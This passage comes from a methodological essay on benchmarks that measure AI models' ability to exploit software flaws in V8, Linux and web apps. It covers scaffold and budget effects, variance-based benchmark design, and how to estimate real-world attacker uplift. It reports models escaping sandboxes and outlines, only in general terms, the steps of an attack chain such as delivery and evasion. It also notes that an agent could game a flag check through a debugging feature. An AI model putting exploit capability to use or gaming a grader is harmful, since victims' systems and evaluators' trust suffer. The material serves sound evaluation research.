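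In ExploitBench, Mythos and GPT-5.5 used the same plain scaffold. Mythos reached code execution on 18 V8 bugs while GPT-5.5 did so on none, so Mythos's advantage on V8 doesn't depend on Claude Code. No such check exists for the Linux kernel, where GPT-5.5 was ahead in ExploitGym. Running GPT-5.5 in Claude Code on the 193 kernel tasks would show how much of that lead comes from Codex.

### A model that gave up early

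Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, a gap of only about 1.7 standard errors. The gap is clearer if we count every takeover, including those through a flaw other than the assigned one. Opus 4.7 then has 9 and Opus 4.6 has 36.

The newer model averaged 14 minutes and 54 model calls per task, compared with 67 minutes and 286 calls for Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues read the newer model's transcripts and found that it often stopped after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. For this reason, they didn't run it at the highest reasoning effort, which they used for Opus 4.6. The comparison therefore mixes differences in at least skill, persistence and the reasoning effort setting.

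Whether persistence should count depends on the claim. If a security team runs Opus 4.7 unattended in Claude Code, the model will stop after a quarter of an hour, and 7 is a fair score for that system. But 7 may be too low as a measure of what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker can easily write a scaffold that prompts it to keep going.

Lee and Brumley's coaching more or less made Opus 4.7 continue. Its average cost rose from $30 to $46 a run, so it evidently did more work. But it gained control inside the sandbox on 12 bugs with or without coaching, and got outside the sandbox on one bug with coaching and none without. Making it continue helped very little, at least on V8. ExploitGym's tasks are different enough that the same coaching might help more there.

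Refusals cause a similar problem. GPT-5.4 declined 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 declined 23, even in tests set up to measure capability. Each refusal counts as a failure, the same as an attempt that ran for two hours without succeeding.

### Turns, hours and dollars

Testers can limit a run by time, turns or cost. Lee and Brumley chose turns because time and cost depend on the company that serves the model. In their tests, Gemini took almost four hours on average to first reach the faulty code and Mythos took 21 minutes, but Gemini used only 2.3 times as many turns. A few very slow runs account for much of Gemini's average time, and under a two-hour limit those runs would have failed because of slow servers.

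Critics of clock limits also point out that the number of calls per task varied about eightfold between models under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, from 54 for Opus 4.7 to 444 for GPT-5.4. Most of that spread arose because Opus 4.7 usually stopped long before the two hours were up. Calls per minute is a fairer measure, and it ranges from 2.1 for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5.

Whether a benchmark limits time or turns could affect a close comparison. At their average speeds, GPT-5.5 could make about 645 calls in two hours and Mythos about 340. A limit of 300 turns for both would have removed GPT-5.5's speed advantage and might have increased Mythos's lead.

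A turn limit also favours models that do more in each turn. Lee and Brumley found that the amount of text a model writes per turn varies roughly threefold. Nor does a turn limit control for price. A Mythos run on V8 cost about $204, enough to pay for 20 runs of GPT-5.5 in Codex. An attacker with a fixed budget would care about success per dollar, while a defender racing to patch a flaw would care about success per hour.

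Raising the time limit helps some models more than others. Wang and colleagues gave Mythos and Opus 4.6 six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 had about 15 successes after half an hour and almost none after that. Mythos was still adding successes after two hours and had not levelled off by the end. In the score model, this is a model-by-budget interaction, so the size of Mythos's lead depends on the time limit. Wang and colleagues didn't give GPT-5.5 a six-hour run, even though it had run out of time on 36% of its tasks, so its ranking against Mythos at six hours is unknown.

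ExploitBench's 300-turn limit probably cut off some successes too. The 41 Mythos runs that got control outside the sandbox first did so at turn 206 on average, with a standard deviation of 67 turns. With a spread that wide, a few of the other runs would probably have succeeded soon after turn 300.

Lee and Brumley argue that budget did not limit the public models at the sandbox barrier, since runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. A run that ends early shows only that the model stopped, but the coached results support their argument. When the coach kept GPT-5.5 working, it did much better inside the sandbox but no better outside it.

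These results suggest plotting successes against turns, hours or dollars rather than reporting a score at a single limit. Each reader can then use the limit that matches their own claim.

### A study of 54 models and 13 scaffolds

The exploit benchmarks have too few scaffolds to estimate σ²_MS properly. Hardy and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of Illinois, used a larger dataset of 29,923 pass/fail results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a Princeton group runs. The results cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks in areas such as web browsing, software repair, scientific programming and airline customer service.

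None of the nine benchmarks tests offensive cyber capability. The study's second dataset, used as a check, includes two tasks from CyberGym, but the fit excluded them because it required at least three tasks per benchmark. Applying the results to exploit benchmarks is therefore an inference from other kinds of agent work.

In logistic mixed models fitted to each benchmark separately, the coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. Scores that are excellent for choosing a product can therefore be a poor guide to which underlying model is best.

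They also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same n tasks:

agreement = (σ²_M + σ²_MV/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_MV/n + σ²_MS + σ²_res/n)

Here V stands for a task. The estimates of agreement between scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests browsing on live websites, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from published papers. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web is 0.004 to 0.58, so scaffolds might agree hardly at all or moderately well on that benchmark.

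Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing how many. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the effect of changing the scaffold varies more from task to task than the effect of changing the model. If this holds for exploit benchmarks, two scaffolds with equal scores might succeed on quite different bugs.

Adding more tasks would help little, since even an unlimited number would raise the model coefficient by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. For Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, the coefficient would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

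Combining benchmarks helped much more. With the same total number of tasks, the projected coefficient rose from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for all nine. Their published estimates show why. On the log-odds scale, the variance between models is about 0.61, the model-by-benchmark interaction 0.27, the model-by-scaffold interaction 0.13, and the three-way interaction 0.30. Putting these into the coefficient formula, with unlimited tasks, gives approximately:

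| | One scaffold | Three scaffolds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One benchmark | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Nine benchmarks | 0.76 | 0.88 |

The bottom-left figure is close to their 0.75. Using nine benchmarks divides both the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, while adding tasks to one benchmark changes neither.

Pooling also saves money. The full set of runs cost over $47,000, while about 14 tasks per benchmark would give an estimated coefficient of 0.71 for $8,144. In a check against four other agent benchmarks, the pooled estimates of model ability had an average rank correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the scores. However, the comparisons relied on as few as six shared models, and the improvement was not statistically clear on any single benchmark.

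Exploit benchmarks may well give different numbers. The study's nine benchmarks differ from one another much more than V8, Linux and FFmpeg do, so pooling targets may help less than pooling benchmarks did. The ExploitGym figures fit this, since a single domain already had a coefficient of 0.82 for the seven models. The study also counts one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, so some of the variance it attributes to models comes from what this section calls budget. Its scaffold estimates are the least certain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, often a general one and one built for that benchmark.

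The result about unlimited tasks should carry over, because it follows from the formula.

### How uncertain the coefficient can be

The coefficient can remain uncertain even after extensive testing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* scored 60,112 responses, but the interval around its coefficient of 0.25 ran from 0 to 0.88. The interval comes from repeatedly resampling the models, and only five had complete data, so more responses per model would barely narrow it.

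The estimate also varied a lot with reasonable changes to the analysis. It was 0.58 without one of the four benchmarks, 0.37 with a method that could keep a sixth model, and 0 on the data before exclusions. The intervals for all three estimates include zero.

A scaffold can greatly change a model's score even when the choice of scaffold explains little of the overall variation. In the study, scaffold choice explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But one scaffold, which splits a question between several model calls, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's score on the same questions by 18.8 points. These two effects nearly cancel in an average.

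Much of this scaffold's effect seems to have come from a design accident. When it split up a multiple-choice question, it dropped the answer options from most of the pieces, which changed the task. Exploit scaffolds can also change the task, in less obvious ways. For example, ExploitBench's plain scaffold cuts command output to 2,000 characters and stops any command after 60 seconds, which could hurt a model that relies on long debugging output.

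### Evidence that scaffolds matter less

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) gives reasons for more optimism. It models the log-odds of success on a coding task as a score for the model plus a score for the scaffold, minus the task's difficulty. There is no model-scaffold interaction (MS) term, so under this formula a good scaffold raises every model's log-odds of success by the same amount.

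They tested the method by predicting results for combinations of model and scaffold that were missing from its data, though the data included each model and each scaffold separately. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the method gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time. A version fitted to all the data, including the results being predicted, reached 95%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figures were 92% and 94%. They also checked the method by comparing model scores from mixed scaffolds with scores from a single fixed scaffold.

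If model and scaffold effects on exploit benchmarks were additive, testers could rank models using one common scaffold, and could correct for different tools by subtracting each tool's effect on the score. The Stanford estimates partly fit this pattern, since the general model-by-scaffold variance was only about a fifth of the variance between models. Most of the departure from additivity came from interactions specific to a benchmark.

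However, this test is easier for the formula than ranking closely matched models would be. On SWE-bench Verified, a prediction based only on how often other agents had solved the task already reached 85%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which tasks are hard. A tool that suits one model could raise its benchmark score by several points, enough to overtake another model, without changing these percentages much.

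Ge and colleagues also warn that separating the model's effect from the scaffold's may stop working as companies train models together with specialized scaffolds. An interaction between the two is most likely to appear with Codex and Claude Code, because they come from the same companies as the models that lead the exploit benchmarks. Testing for it requires at least two strong models, each run in both tools on the same bugs with the same budget.

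## Designing a benchmark that covers more targets

A tester needs results from several programs to support a claim about software in general. The tester has to choose which programs to use, how many bugs to take from each, and how finely to grade the attempts. Each new program needs its own setup, and detailed grading adds to that work, so a tester with limited resources has to trade these choices off against each other.

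### Defining the population

The tester first writes down which software and which flaws the claim will cover. The tester then needs a list of flaws to draw from, which survey statisticians call a sampling frame. Nobody has a list of every flaw in every program, so every frame omits some flaws, and the tester has to exclude those from the claim.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), in *CVE-Bench*, started from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and considered everything published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. They kept critical flaws in free, open-source web applications and dropped any that they couldn't reproduce or that depended on one platform, such as Windows. This left 40. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, took 40 flaws in 25 systems from public bug bounty reports, so somebody had paid for each one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*,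 took their flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests more than 1,000 open-source projects. (Zhun Wang led both CyberGym and ExploitGym.)

The date window in CVE-Bench comes closest to a random sample, since nobody picked the applications for being interesting. But the window covers only six weeks, and 12 of the 40 flaws are in content management software. CyberGym includes only flaws that automated tools can find, nearly all of them memory errors in C and C++ code. That restriction affects scores. On ExploitGym's V8 tasks, Wang and colleagues found that models did better on flaws reported by people than on flaws found by automated testing, so two V8 benchmarks that draw on different sources of flaws could give quite different results.

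Testers should also record which bugs they discard. ExploitGym began with 403 V8 candidates and kept 185. If the discarded bugs were mostly the difficult ones, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set of candidates. The kept and discarded bugs would then differ in severity, age or location in the program, and testers need a list of both to check.

### Dividing the software into strata

A simple random draw returns mostly whatever is common on the list. In CyberGym, ten projects hold 37.6% of the tasks. The programming tools in GNU Binutils have 103, while nginx has one. To avoid this, testers can divide the population into strata, or groups of similar software, and choose targets within each:

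| Stratum | Possible targets | Existing tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser engines | V8, SpiderMonkey | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro |
| Open-source kernels | Linux, FreeBSD | ExploitGym (Linux only) |
| Network services | nginx, Samba, BIND | a few in CyberGym |
| Web applications | WordPress plugins, online shops | CVE-Bench, BountyBench |
| Mobile and Windows systems | Android, iOS, Windows | KEX-bench (Windows kernel only) |
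| Embedded devices | router and camera firmware | none in these benchmarks |
| Smart contracts | lending and trading contracts | SCONE-bench |

The thinly covered strata are also harder to test. Apple and Microsoft don't publish most of their source code, so a tester can't rebuild an old version with extra checks. Embedded devices need an emulator or the physical hardware. A team that lacks the resources to test a stratum should not claim that its results cover it.

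Each stratum needs at least two targets. If Linux were the only kernel tested, it would be impossible to tell from the scores whether they reflected skill at kernels in general or just skill at Linux. Having two or more targets per stratum also lets the analysis treat the strata as fixed and the programs within them as random, which suits a claim about these seven kinds of software.

Testers should also set the weight of each stratum before they see any scores. Otherwise they can pick weights that make a particular model win, as they could with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym.

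### How many targets and how many tasks

A D-study can answer this before anyone builds the benchmark. Take some invented components for a group of closely matched models, in squared percentage points:

- σ²_M is 4, so a typical model is about 2 points above or below the average in general skill.
- σ²_MT is 18, so a typical model gains or loses about 4 points on any particular target.
- The task-level error is 1,200 per task. A pass/fail task has about this much variance when the success rate is 14%, which is close to GPT-5.5's rate on ExploitGym.

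Leaving scaffolds aside, the coefficient for n_t targets and N tasks in total is

Eρ² = 4 / (4 + 18/n_t + 1,200/N)

For 180 tasks on one target, this is 4 / (4 + 18 + 6.7), or 0.14. Other designs give:

| Total tasks | One target | Six targets | Twelve targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 720 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Spreading 180 tasks over six targets doubles the coefficient without more runs. Quadrupling the tasks on one target barely raises it, because the coefficient for one target cannot exceed 0.18 here.

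Going from six targets to twelve helps much less. With 180 tasks on six targets, the error from tasks is 6.7 and the error from targets is only 3, so doubling the tasks gives 0.39, compared with 0.33 for doubling the targets. With 180 tasks on one target, adding a second target helps more, giving 0.20, compared with 0.16 for doubling the tasks. The two errors are equal at about 67 tasks per target (1,200/18), so adding tasks helps more below that number and adding targets helps more above it.

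This comparison ignores prices. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests adding costs to the D-study and looking for the best design at each budget. If every target has the same setup cost and every task the same cost to build and run, the best number of tasks per target is

√(67 × cost of a target / cost of a task)

The best number of tasks per target is about 8 if adding a target takes no more work than adding a task, and about 41 if it takes 25 times as much. Teams that can add targets easily with a uniform setup should therefore cover many targets, while teams that write special checking code for each program should cover fewer targets with more tasks on each.

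No design in the table reaches 0.8. Reaching it for closely matched models would take more than 18 targets, and even with 36 targets it would take 2,400 tasks. Separating strong models from weak ones takes far fewer tasks. With the variances estimated for ExploitGym's seven models (about 39 for general skill and 7 for the interaction), 180 tasks on a single domain would give about 0.74. It makes sense to decide which models the benchmark has to tell apart before adding more targets.

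Real variance components have to come from a pilot that runs a few models on a few tasks from each of several targets. If σ²_MT is much larger in the full results than in the pilot, the planned coefficient was too high and the tester should recalculate it.

### When targets have unequal numbers of tasks

The formula assumes that every target has the same number of tasks. If the numbers differ, 1/n_t becomes the sum of the squares of each target's share of the tasks. CyberGym's 188 projects are then equivalent to only about 46 projects with equal numbers of tasks. With the invented components, CyberGym's coefficient would be about 0.77.

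Giving every project equal weight to correct the imbalance would lower the coefficient to about 0.58. CyberGym has 51 projects with one task each, and a lucky success in one of them would count as much as the average result across Binutils's 103 tasks. When Wang and colleagues recalculated CyberGym scores with equal weights, their conclusions held, but their models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 17.9%, which made them easier to rank than models with similar scores.

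### Crossing classes with targets

To separate skill with a bug class from skill with a particular program, the tester picks a few classes that occur in several targets and takes some bugs of each class from each of those targets. A class that occurs in only one stratum can stay in the benchmark, but its results can't support a claim about the class in general. If a model seems weak on a class in one program but not in another, the program is probably the cause.

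CyberGym sorts its tasks into 28 types by how the program crashed, but Wang and colleagues warn that these types may not match the underlying causes. Someone has to read the patches to assign proper vulnerability classes. Web applications need different classes, such as missing permission checks. BountyBench covers nine of the ten categories in OWASP's standard list of web risks.

### Running a second scaffold

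Only a shared subset of the tasks needs to run in both scaffolds. It should be spread across the targets, and every model in the comparison should attempt it in both. A subset of 60 out of 180 tasks adds a third to the running cost.

CyberGym shows why it matters to test each model in several scaffolds. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, and each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks. Together, the four solved 18.4%, so they succeeded on quite different bugs. Some of that difference is luck, since another run in the same scaffold would also have solved some different tasks. Because the experiment used only one model, it also can't show whether a scaffold suits some models better than others.

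The effect of a scaffold can also depend on the task. In BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of the flaws when run in the team's own scaffold and 57.5% when run in Claude Code. Claude Code did better at patching, fixing 87.5% of the flaws, while the team's scaffold fixed no more than 60%. The scaffold can matter even more in attacks on whole networks. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical assets in 3 of 40 simulated networks with one system and in 37 with another.

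If two models swap places between scaffolds on the shared subset, the full results can't support a ranking of the models alone.

### Keeping anchor tasks

Anchor tasks, which stay the same in two or more versions of a benchmark, make those versions comparable. Suppose an old model scored 40% on last year's version and a new model scores 40% on this year's. If the new model scores 20 points higher on the anchors, it is the stronger model and this year's version is harder.

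CVE-Bench shows why different versions of a benchmark need tasks or models in common. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that the best score on its original design rose from 12.5% in March 2025 to 90% in February 2026. Version 2.0 fixed problems with task validity, and version 2.1.0 replaced one success condition with a stricter one, remote code execution. Without shared tasks or models, scores on 2.1.0 can't be compared with the earlier ones.

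Anchors should be of moderate difficulty. By the AIMS Lab formula, a task that a model solves half the time gives about five times as much information about its ability as one it solves 95% of the time. The original 41 V8 bugs are therefore not useful as anchors for models at GPT-6 Astra's level. The benchmark also needs enough anchors. With 30 anchors and one attempt at each, the difference between two models' scores could have a standard error of 13 percentage points.

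An anchor has to behave the same way every year. Lee and Brumley kept every component in ExploitBench at a fixed version because later updates can stop an old exploit from working, a problem they say affected CyberGym. If the components change, every model's score drops on the same tasks at once. Rerunning an input known to trigger the bug before each round of testing catches this early.

### Holding back bugs and whole targets

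Using newly disclosed bugs protects a benchmark against models that recall published exploits, as Astra did on the original V8 set, and keeping tasks private protects it against developers who train on them. A task can be both private and based on a new bug, but a private task built from an old, famous flaw offers little protection against recall.

A held-back set has to be fairly large to show whether contamination affects success rates. Wang and colleagues compared four models' success rates on CyberGym bugs from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. They found no statistically significant differences and concluded that contamination had little effect. But the newer sets had only 88 to 142 bugs. GPT-4.1's rate fell by about two fifths, from 9.7% to 5.6%, and even that drop was not statistically significant. They would have needed nearly 300 newer bugs to have an 80% chance of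 detecting a fall from 10% to 5%.

These checks also expire. CyberGym's latest flaws date from April 2025, so current models have probably trained on material from after all of them.

Testing on held-back V8 bugs, whether new or private, doesn't reveal heavy training on V8, because practice on V8 helps with those bugs too. The tester can detect such training by keeping an entire target secret, such as a second JavaScript engine that the public documents never mention. If a developer's model does unusually well on V8 but poorly on the hidden engine compared with other models, much of its V8 score probably comes from practice on V8.

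### Reporting results by target

A benchmark report should list every model's attempts, successes, scaffold and budget for each target. Other people can then apply their own weights, estimate the variance components and notice large exceptions, like the ExploitGym kernel result, which was not visible in the overall totals. If the ranking of models changes when each target gets equal weight, the overall score depends on the mix of tasks.

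The results for each target are too noisy to rank models on that target alone. With 15 tasks and a success rate of 14%, a model's score on one target has a standard error of 9 points, while the typical model-by-target effect in the worked example is about 4 points. A mixed model, which pulls extreme results from small samples towards the average, gives better estimates for individual targets than the raw percentages.

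### Breadth and depth in existing designs

The existing benchmarks have made very different trades:

| Benchmark | Flaws | Targets | What earns credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 1 | each of 16 capabilities |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 163 | code execution through the assigned flaw |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 188 | a crash that the patch prevents |
| BountyBench (exploit tasks) | 40 | 25 | the specific harm in the bug report |
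| CVE-Bench | 40 | 26 | any one of eight outcomes |

CyberGym covers by far the most flaws, but its grader checks only as far as the second of the five stages from flaw to takeover. Its results can support a broad claim about triggering memory errors. They are weak evidence about exploitation, because on V8 most models could trigger many flaws long before they could take over the engine.

ExploitBench's detailed grading is hard to apply to other programs. Some of its middle capabilities concern how V8 stores JavaScript objects, which a web server doesn't have. The grader also depends on the attack being a script, because it adds special functions to V8 that the script calls to prove what it can do. An attack on nginx arrives as network traffic and has no such functions to call. The number of stages also changes, since a program without a sandbox has no sandbox-escape stage.

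A target-neutral check such as ExploitGym's flag loses that detail because it records only complete success. It can also be too lenient. Lee and Brumley note that an agent could reach a flag through a debugging feature that no real attacker would have. Their own V8 check is stricter, but it rejects some genuine exploits that finish in a different part of the program. They consider the flag better for counting how many bugs lead to any code execution.

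Target-neutral checks still require some work for each target. Wang and colleagues left script interpreters such as mruby out of ExploitGym because their scripts can run system commands without exploiting anything. They also had to remove similar functions from V8's test program.

The eight outcomes in CVE-Bench cover several kinds of harm, including reading a database, logging in as an administrator and making a site stop responding. All eight earn the same credit, so a model that only knocks sites offline could score the same as one that steals their data. Reporting which outcome each successful attack achieved would distinguish the two models.

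### A deep core with a shallow ring

A benchmark can combine detailed and simple grading by applying them to different sets of targets. The first set has one target, or perhaps two, with many bugs and detailed grading stages. The second has more targets, with a few bugs each and simple checks. Every model attempts both sets.

Three checks work on most C and C++ programs: whether the agent reached the faulty code, whether it triggered the flaw in the vulnerable version only, and whether it captured a flag. The tester also applies these checks to the core tasks, so every task gets a score on the common scale and the core tasks also get a detailed one. For web applications and smart contracts, where reaching the code and triggering the flaw are less meaningful, the common score can use only the final outcome.

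Including the core reduces precision only slightly. A benchmark with 48 bugs in V8 and 12 in each of eleven other targets has 180 tasks. With the components from the worked example, its coefficient is 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the same number of tasks split evenly, with 15 bugs in each of twelve targets. The V8 sample is slightly larger than ExploitBench's and gives the same detail about where models get stuck.

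Rankings of models across software in general should use only the common score. The detailed stages apply to the core, so averaging them with pass/fail results would give V8 extra influence. A model that leads on the core but not on the ring probably has V8-specific skill. If a model does about equally well on both, its V8 results are a somewhat better guide to other programs, though the ring's pass/fail results can't show that the model gets stuck at the same stages there.

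### What building and running cost

Running costs depend mostly on the model and the task. Mythos Preview cost about $204 per run on ExploitBench, or about $25,000 for three runs on each of the 41 V8 bugs. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on ExploitGym, or $31,000 for all 898 tasks. A full run of CyberGym cost about $3,000 with 2025 models in their cheaper modes. If every task cost as much as a Mythos Preview run on V8, one attempt at each of 720 tasks would cost about $147,000 per model.

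For ranking models, it's usually better to spend money on new bugs than on repeated attempts at the same ones, because new bugs average out the choice of bug as well as luck. Some repeats are still necessary to tell luck from a real model-by-vulnerability effect, but repeating a subset of the tasks is enough for that.

CyberGym also has a random subset of 300 tasks for teams with less money. That subset would keep only about ten of the 51 projects that have a single task. Sampling separately from each stratum would keep a better spread of projects.

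The labor to build a benchmark can cost more than running it. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours to set up and exploit each CVE-Bench flaw. At that rate, one person would need roughly two to ten years to build 720 tasks. For BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues had to install each system, fill its database, and write an exploit and often a patch for each flaw. They also wrote tests to check that the software still worked, and ran those tests repeatedly to find the ones that failed at random.

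Automation is faster but introduces its own errors. For CyberGym, a language model filtered the developers' notes on each fix and turned them into task descriptions. Experts checked 150 of the tasks it kept and found that six lacked enough information to locate the flaw. Every model tends to fail tasks like these, even when similar bugs in the same program are easy.

### Impossible tasks and wrong flaws

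Benchmark results don't show whether an unsolved task is impossible or just hard. The first ExploitGym runs left 659 tasks unsolved. Its creators estimate that 300 to 390 of those were possible, and newer models have probably solved some of them.

Impossible tasks waste money and lower the coefficient. If 35% of the tasks in the worked example were impossible, only 117 of the 180 tasks on twelve targets could be solved, and the coefficient would fall from 0.33 to 0.25. Impossible tasks can also create a false model-by-target interaction. On a target where most bugs are impossible to exploit, even a much stronger model can lead by only a few points, so its advantage seems to vanish there. One warning sign is that several models keep improving on other tests but level off at the same score on this target.

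A reference exploit proves that a task is possible. CVE-Bench and BountyBench have one for every flaw, and some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks come with one. Requiring one for every task would exclude flaws that can be exploited but are too hard for the benchmark's builders, and those flaws are the most useful for testing very strong models. As a compromise, experts could examine a random sample of the unsolved tasks and estimate how many are impossible. Deleting every task that no model has solved would be a mistake because it would remove the hardest solvable tasks along with the impossible ones.

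Agents can also succeed through a flaw other than the one being tested. BountyBench runs each exploit on the patched version too, and an exploit that still works there must have used something else. This check is simpler than asking an AI judge, and it works well for web applications. It's less reliable for memory flaws, because a patch can change the program's memory layout enough to break an exploit that never used the patched flaw.

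An incomplete patch can make the grader mark a correct answer wrong. In CyberGym, agents' inputs crashed the patched version 759 times. Wang and colleagues traced some of these crashes to 18 incomplete patches and replaced those patched versions with later ones.

### Publishing the tasks

Publishing a benchmark lets other people check it, but it also lets developers train on it and gives attackers worked examples. ExploitGym includes only flaws that the software's makers have already patched, and CyberGym waits at least three months after the patch. Reference exploits are more sensitive than the tasks, and most ExploitGym tasks don't have one. Wang and colleagues say this also helps limit contamination, because models have fewer complete solutions to memorize.

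Models are least likely to have memorized the newest bugs, but these are also the most dangerous to publish because many machines are still unpatched. One solution is for the tester to keep each batch of bugs private for a year or so, then publish it and switch to a new one. A small set of tasks would stay private and be used alongside every batch, so that scores can be compared across batches. If the tester publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch at the start, outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed the tasks after seeing the scores.

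Tests can also turn up new flaws by accident. CyberGym asked agents to reproduce known flaws, and some of their inputs triggered flaws that nobody had reported. A tester therefore needs a procedure for reporting new flaws to the software's makers, and has to hold back the relevant transcripts until there is a patch.

Rotating the benchmark's tasks requires ongoing work. At CVE-Bench's rate of 5 to 24 hours per flaw, replacing 60 tasks a year would take 300 to 1,440 hours.

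## Judging claims about real-world uplift

Even a benchmark with hundreds of targets measures only what a model can do when testers give it a flaw and a copy of the software to practise on. But people who make decisions about AI and hacking usually want to know how much more damage attackers would do with the model than without it.

### A difference between two groups of attackers

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as the change in human capability or performance that is attributable to AI access. For a given type of attacker and a given goal, we can write it as

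uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Real-world uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do without it. A benchmark measures neither. What people can do with the model depends on the people themselves, who may use it badly or add skills it lacks, and what they can do without it doesn't involve the model.

Suppose a model working alone can break into 60% of a set of systems. A government hacking team that can break into 58% without the model might reach 65% with it, an uplift of 7 percentage points. A beginner who never succeeds alone might reach 50%, an uplift of 50 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model with a single solo score can give different users very different amounts of uplift.

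The solo score comes closest to measuring uplift for a beginner. If an agent needs no help and its user could do nothing without it, the agent's success rate is roughly the user's uplift. This assumes that the beginner can get access to the model and knows to give it the whole task.

"Without the model" also needs a definition. Attackers can already download free models, so a company deciding whether to release a new one should compare attackers who have it with attackers who use the best alternative. Comparing them with attackers who have no AI at all would exaggerate the effect of the release.

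### From a working exploit to a successful attack

Lee and Brumley write that reading ExploitBench scores as a rate of successful attacks "would treat reaching a capability as equivalent to operationalizing it." Several steps lie between reaching a capability and using it in an attack.

An attacker first needs a flaw, which ExploitBench supplies along with its patch. Attackers who use an N-day still have to find unpatched machines, and those who want a zero-day have to search for one, as GPT-6 Cyber did in OpenAI's Linux run.

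Attackers need to know which version of V8 the victim has, because an exploit written for one build may fail on the next. In ExploitBench, the agent always has a copy of the target build.

Reliability matters more in an attack than in the benchmark, where agents can submit as often as they want. A failed attempt on a real victim can crash the program and attract attention. But attackers can practise on their own copy first if they have the right version.

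The attacker then has to get the exploit to the victim, since a V8 exploit does nothing until the victim's browser runs the attacker's code. OpenAI's experts tested more of the steps in an attack than the benchmark does. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's browser attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file, but a real attacker would still have to get the victim to open that file.

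Avoiding detection is a separate skill from the one exploit benchmarks measure. On Irregular's short tasks, Astra scored 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its 52% in evasion was almost the same as Sol's 51%.

An attacker who gets into one machine usually has to move through the network to reach anything valuable. Lee and Brumley say this depends on how the network is configured rather than on building memory exploits, so they leave it out of their benchmark.

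Finally, uplift depends on what the attacker could already do. In an invented example, a working exploit reaches the victim 30% of the time, goes unnoticed in 50% of those cases, and leads to the valuable machines in 60% of the cases that remain. If a new model raises the attacker's chance of having a working exploit from 10% to 80%, the chance of a successful attack rises eightfold, from 0.9% to 7.2%.

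If an attacker can also get in with stolen passwords half the time, the same model raises their chance of success only from 15.5% to 18.6%, because they often don't need the exploit.

Both calculations assume that the model helps only with the exploit. A model that also writes persuasive emails or plans a route through the network would raise the other percentages too, so an exploit score can understate uplift as well as overstate it.

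### Trials with people

The direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to attempt attacks with or without the model. No adequate trial of this kind seems to be public for hacking with current models, and the nearest studies have no proper comparison group.

The best of these studies is *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), which covers 41 players in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 new challenges. All 41 could use an AI assistant, so the results don't show how they would have done without it. The other 54 contestants aren't a control group, because people chose whether to join the study.

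Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, using 12 combinations of scaffold and Claude model. The strongest earned 4,900 of the 7,700 points for about $96, enough for second place overall. Because it was the best of 12, its score somewhat overstates how well a typical agent would do. But it beat most of the human teams, so people can evidently do worse with a model's help than an agent does alone. Tang and colleagues found that poor prompts and missing context often held players back more than the AI's reasoning did.

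The benefit of AI also seems to depend on the user. Players who knew little about hacking but had a lot of experience with AI got competitive scores, while players with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. The groups were small, so this is only suggestive.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner with an AI hacking tool for almost a year, then compared the beginner's results on five challenges with those of 29 contestants from the previous year's competition. One person can't represent beginners in general, and almost a year of practice may account for much of the result.

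A proper trial would be feasible but fairly large. Suppose 20% of people can complete an attack in a test environment without the model and 40% can with it. A trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Keeping the groups separate is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, warns that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that performance bonuses give them a reason to. Participants who know each other may also share answers. In the example, if a fifth of the control group secretly used the model, the group's success rate would rise to 24%, and the trial would need about 130 people per group.

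Results from uplift trials may not generalize either. If everyone attacks the same program, the trial measures uplift on that program, and the effect could be quite different on another. Most volunteers will also be students or security staff, who may use a model differently from criminals.

### A simulated company network

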